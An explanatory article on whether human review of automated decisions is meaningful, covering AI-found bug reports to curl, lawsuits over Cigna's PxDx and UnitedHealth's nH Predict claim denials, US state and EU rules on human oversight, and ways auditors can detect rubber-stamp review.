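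Curl's maintainers can still pick out an urgent report by hand. When Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw on 15 September, the maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The rarity of such serious reports helped. But a team that sees only one in several hundred could fall into the habits behind alert fatigue in hospitals.

### Sending a fix with the report

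Of the remedies here, only a proposed fix directly shortens the work on real flaws. In the earlier example, suppose that good fixes cut the time for each real report from ten hours to six. Six real and four false reports then take 44 hours a week, still more than the team's 40. If a filter also removes the false reports, the work takes 36 hours and the team can keep up. The filter alone would not be enough, because the six real reports would still take 60 hours.

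Actual savings may be smaller. Some of the fixes that Anthropic sent to curl in November were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study an overlong report and write the fix. One proposed fix would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A maintainer who trusted that fix would have made a commission error and shipped a new flaw to billions of devices.

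A fix that stops the attached test from working can also distract a busy maintainer from checking whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers give the fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes and gaps, so maintainers may soon receive a new report about a flaw they overlooked.

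## Insurance claims: what the law counts as human review

Health insurers can save money by checking AI flags quickly, because they avoid paying a claim whenever its denial goes unchallenged. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In two lawsuits, patients accuse large insurers of letting software make these decisions instead of doctors. Neither case has reached trial, and no court has decided whether the central accusations are true.

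### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica described PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a bill includes a test that isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the software flags the mismatch, and a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denial. Former employees said directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

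Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time over the two months. The average could hide some careful reviews among careless ones, but one director alone denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even working on nothing else for eight hours a day, that director would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

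Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. PxDx made it worthwhile to deny them, also without review. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to PxDx and expected the change to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Without PxDx, Cigna would probably have paid claims that small without reviewing them.

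Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because reviews take place after treatment. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The objection to the word may be fair, since the system former staff described is closer to a lookup table than to a model that learns. But the patients' complaint is about who made the decision, and either kind of system could replace a doctor.

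The first important ruling was the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When deciding such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the patients' account is true and asks whether it would amount to a breach of the law. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, ruling that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients allege, couldn't even oversee the software.

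The judge ruled for Cigna on other points. One of the company's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the six patients had received none. The patients' lawyers offered no contrary evidence, so the judge dismissed those three patients' claims about the system. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits.

Two named patients remain in the case. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

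### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

The other lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mostly for older people. After a serious illness or injury, a patient may need weeks of care in a nursing facility, and the insurer can stop paying partway through. A program called nH Predict estimates how much care the patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

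According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement, whatever the treating physician recommended, and that employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs. They say patients win more than 90% of appeals against claim denials. They also accuse the company of issuing a new denial as soon as a patient wins an appeal, and of paying the few people who reach the last stage so that no case gets to court.

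UnitedHealth denies all this. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied using nH Predict at all, but its later position is narrower. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, which is part of UnitedHealth, said the tool is a guide that helps families and providers plan care and isn't used for coverage decisions. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make those decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also disputes the appeal figures, objecting that the 90% seems to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general.

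In February 2025 the judge let two of the seven claims continue, both based on the insurance contract. Federal law overrode the other five. UnitedHealth stated in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, and the court will have to decide whether the company kept to that. Patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before they sue, but the judge excused these patients because the alleged cycle of denials would make finishing it almost impossible.

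A year later, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over evidence, including documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to hand over the program's code, data or rules. The case may therefore reveal more about the pressure on staff to follow the tool than about how often the tool was right.

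The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the subsidiary that runs it. This fits the patients' account, but the company also brought in the subsidiary to manage the care, so the software may not account for the increase. The order explicitly leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

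*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Both courts relied heavily on what the insurers had promised in their documents. An insurer could weaken similar cases in future by promising less, for example that doctors will "oversee" decisions instead of making them. A statute can prevent that by specifying what a reviewer has to do.

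### What American states require

California already reserved medical denials for physicians and other qualified professionals, and the judge in the Cigna case applied that rule. Since January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has also required the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which a director can't do without opening the file. Insurers may still use AI, but a tool can't base its output solely on data about groups of people, which would matter for any program that compares a patient with similar ones. Insurers must also review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools.

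Other states set different standards. In Nebraska, AI can't be the sole basis for a medical denial, so an insurer can argue that any human step, even a click, means the AI was not the only basis. Texas goes further and forbids automated systems to make a denial "wholly or partly". A click is not enough there, but it is less clear whether a doctor may read a model's recommendation, think about it and agree. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An auditor could check fairly easily whether the director reviewed each denial, but a computer log contains little evidence of independent judgement. None of the four laws sets a minimum time per case.

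State laws also don't cover everyone. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state rules except those on licensing and insurers' solvency, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the UnitedHealth patients even if they had all lived in California. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to run the plan. Federal law exempts most of these plans from state insurance rules too.

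### A score can be the decision

European data protection law gives rights to the person affected rather than listing what a doctor must do. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually contest the result and demand that a human look at the case. The obvious way to avoid the rule is to have somebody approve whatever the computer produces.

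In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. In the case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court noted that this argument could leave her with no way to get an explanation from anyone, because a lender generally can't explain a score that another company has calculated.

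Applied to an insurer, this test would turn on how much the doctor relied on the software rather than on whether the doctor signed the letter. If the insurer nearly always stopped paying on day 14 when the software estimated a 14-day stay in a nursing facility, the estimate could count as the decision, even though a medical director signed each letter. The court did not say how much reliance is enough. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, because a careful doctor will also agree with a very accurate tool nearly every time.

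The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that human involvement is meaningful only if it is active and the reviewer has the authority and competence to go against the system. The reviewer should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information, including factors the system did not consider. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. Reviewers can agree with the system, but the organisation needs evidence of how they reached their decisions.

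The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to UK law. The Act relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions in general but kept strict ones for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records, so the definition still matters for medical claims.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. It also contains the duty, mentioned earlier, to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

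Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a supplier can't satisfy the duty about automation bias with just a paragraph in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing fails that standard. They also argue that a supplier worried about fines may attach so many warnings to its output that reviewers reject good recommendations, which harms the organisation using the system and the people it decides about.

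Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. A reviewer can make the same mistake without a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

The experts would also need to know the right decision, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose supplier considers it fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If it invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, it fails that test (three is 75% of four), but the employer may look at the candidates and conclude that the choice was fair. Medical necessity can be just as contentious. ProPublica described a case in which Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second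 Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then ruled that the test had been necessary.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims. A European insurer with a system like PxDx might therefore fall outside Article 14 and be subject mainly to the GDPR.

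### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person who has the chance to correct a machine will do so reasonably well. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, rejected that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. People follow wrong advice, override right advice and struggle to judge how accurate a prediction is. More detailed explanations don't reliably help.

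Green then argues that such policies can be worse than useless. An agency that wants to introduce a doubtful algorithm can answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. The algorithm gains acceptance because of a safeguard that doesn't work, and when something goes wrong, a front-line employee gets the blame rather than the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. Green wants institutions to be responsible for oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and could reject it.

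Green was writing about governments, but his argument fits former employees' description of PxDx well. Because of the signatures, Cigna could tell a court that its doctors decide claims, instead of having to defend using its list of accepted tests to decide them.

One reply is that reviewers like these never had a fair chance. They need time, and they need authority to disagree without endangering their jobs, which UnitedHealth's staff lacked if the allegations are true. With both, a doctor reviewing claims would have an advantage over the software, because the patient's file contains facts that the software isn't given. Two former Cigna doctors said that claims headed for automatic denial didn't even include the patient's gender. Allegheny's hotline screeners corrected faulty scores under similar conditions, with the original records one screen away. So Green's claim that people can't do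 the task is weaker when reviewers have information the model lacks than when they can only look at the same evidence again.

Training is a less convincing reply. The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to faulty advice after their course on language models, and Skitka's explanations did not reduce omission errors.

Audits and outcome tests can show whether human review works without assuming that the reviewer is reliable. An auditor can plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch, or compare the final decisions with the software's own output to see whether review improved them. Green could accept both, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. The remaining dispute is over what should happen while that evidence is missing. Most of the laws described here let an organisation use the system as long as a suitable person is in charge, whereas Green would make it wait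 for the evidence. Waiting would prevent harm from bad systems but also delay good ones, and in insurance the decisions people make now are sometimes slow and inconsistent.

### Who the reviewer is, and what they know about the advice

Laws usually describe the reviewer by qualification, such as a licensed physician. Qualifications may be a poor guide to how well someone does a particular checking task. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes how Dobolyi and colleagues studied this question for face recognition. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and the researchers compared people's judgements of how alike faces were with those of six commercial and open-source systems. Ability varied widely, and people with higher scores tended to agree more with the algorithms about which faces were similar.

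The study suggests that a police force or an airport should test its reviewers as it would test software. The participants weren't reviewing matches flagged by a system, however, so the study doesn't measure how many false matches each kind of person would catch. Dobolyi also points out that an average person may be less accurate than a good system, so having one review every match could make the results worse.

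If the most talented reviewers see faces much as the algorithm does, the same lookalikes may fool both, and choosing those reviewers would make the human check less independent than it seems. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people with strong but similar abilities would still help catch careless mistakes, but perhaps not a very convincing lookalike.

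Reviewers' beliefs about the source of advice can also affect their decisions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which education experts graded students' work using a recommended grade. The recommendations were identical, but some experts thought they came from an AI and others thought they came from a person. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that experts who saw a recommendation harsher than their own view raised the grade by more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker also reports a 22% larger "equity gap" in the AI group but doesn't define the gap clearly, so the direction of the effect is easier to interpret than its size.

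The experts seem to have felt freer to correct a machine than a colleague, which is different from both automation bias and simple distrust of machines. This could be an improvement if experts defer too much to colleagues, or a new source of unfairness if a student's grade depends on a label. The effect may not carry over to other work, since the label made little difference in the experiment with physicians that Sánchez reviewed.

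Article 14 expects reviewers to understand the AI system's limits and watch for automation bias. They can hardly do that if the organisation hides the source of a recommendation until they have decided, because they won't know that they are looking at an AI's output. The organisation could avoid this conflict by having reviewers decide before they see any recommendation, but they would then have to review every case in full.

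### Signs that a review is nominal

A regulator who suspects that reviewers are signing off on recommendations without reviewing them can look at three figures most organisations already have: the time spent on each case, the share of recommendations reviewers override, and the share of decisions reversed on appeal.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. Anna signs them in batches. Ben reads every file and overrides 70 of the wrong denials and 10 of the right ones. Carl keeps each file open for five minutes while he does something else and overrides 80 at random, so he corrects only eight of the wrong ones. The last two rows of the table show the share of appeals that would succeed if the appeal panel were always right. In the first, all denied patients are equally likely to appeal. In the second, 25% of wrongly denied patients appeal, but only 1%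 of rightly denied patients do.

| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1 second | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Override rate | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong denials that remain | 100 | 30 | 92 |
| Appeals that succeed, if everyone is equally likely to appeal | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Appeals that succeed, if wrongly denied patients appeal more often | 74% | 46% | 74% |

Review times can expose Anna but not Carl, because a very short time can prove that nobody read the file, but a long time can't prove that somebody did. A legal minimum would lead people to leave files open. A short review can also be legitimate if the question is simple, such as whether the hospital has sent the same bill twice. Averages are especially unreliable, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of instant ones. An auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times, and at whether several decisions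 share the same time stamp.

Ben and Carl look equally diligent by override rate, although Carl leaves three times as many wrong denials in place. A rate near zero is suspicious here only because we know that 10% of the recommendations are wrong. If one in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only one in 1,000. An override target would be no better than a minimum review time, since reviewers could meet it the way Carl does.

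The reversal rate on appeal depends on who appeals. Ben's 46% in the last row is far higher than Anna's 10% in the row above, so a regulator who compared two insurers by this figure could conclude that the careful one was careless. The regulator would also learn little about patients who never appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 50 out of 1,000 denied patients appeal and 45 win, the success rate is 90%, but the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong could be anything from 4.5% to 99.5%.

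The insurer can also influence the figure. An insurer that pays anyone who persists, as the patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing, will lose many appeals whether or not its denials were wrong, while one whose own doctors handle the first appeal may lose very few. In the vitamin D case, the internal appeal would have counted in Cigna's favour and the external one against it.

The three figures are more informative together. Nobody can read a file in one second. Carl's success rate on appeal is the same as Anna's, which suggests that his overrides achieve nothing. But none of the figures measures how many wrong denials remain. To find out, an insurer could draw 400 denials at random and have independent doctors decide each one from the full file, without seeing the original decision. That would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes per file, the review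 would take 67 hours, less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing 300,000 denials.
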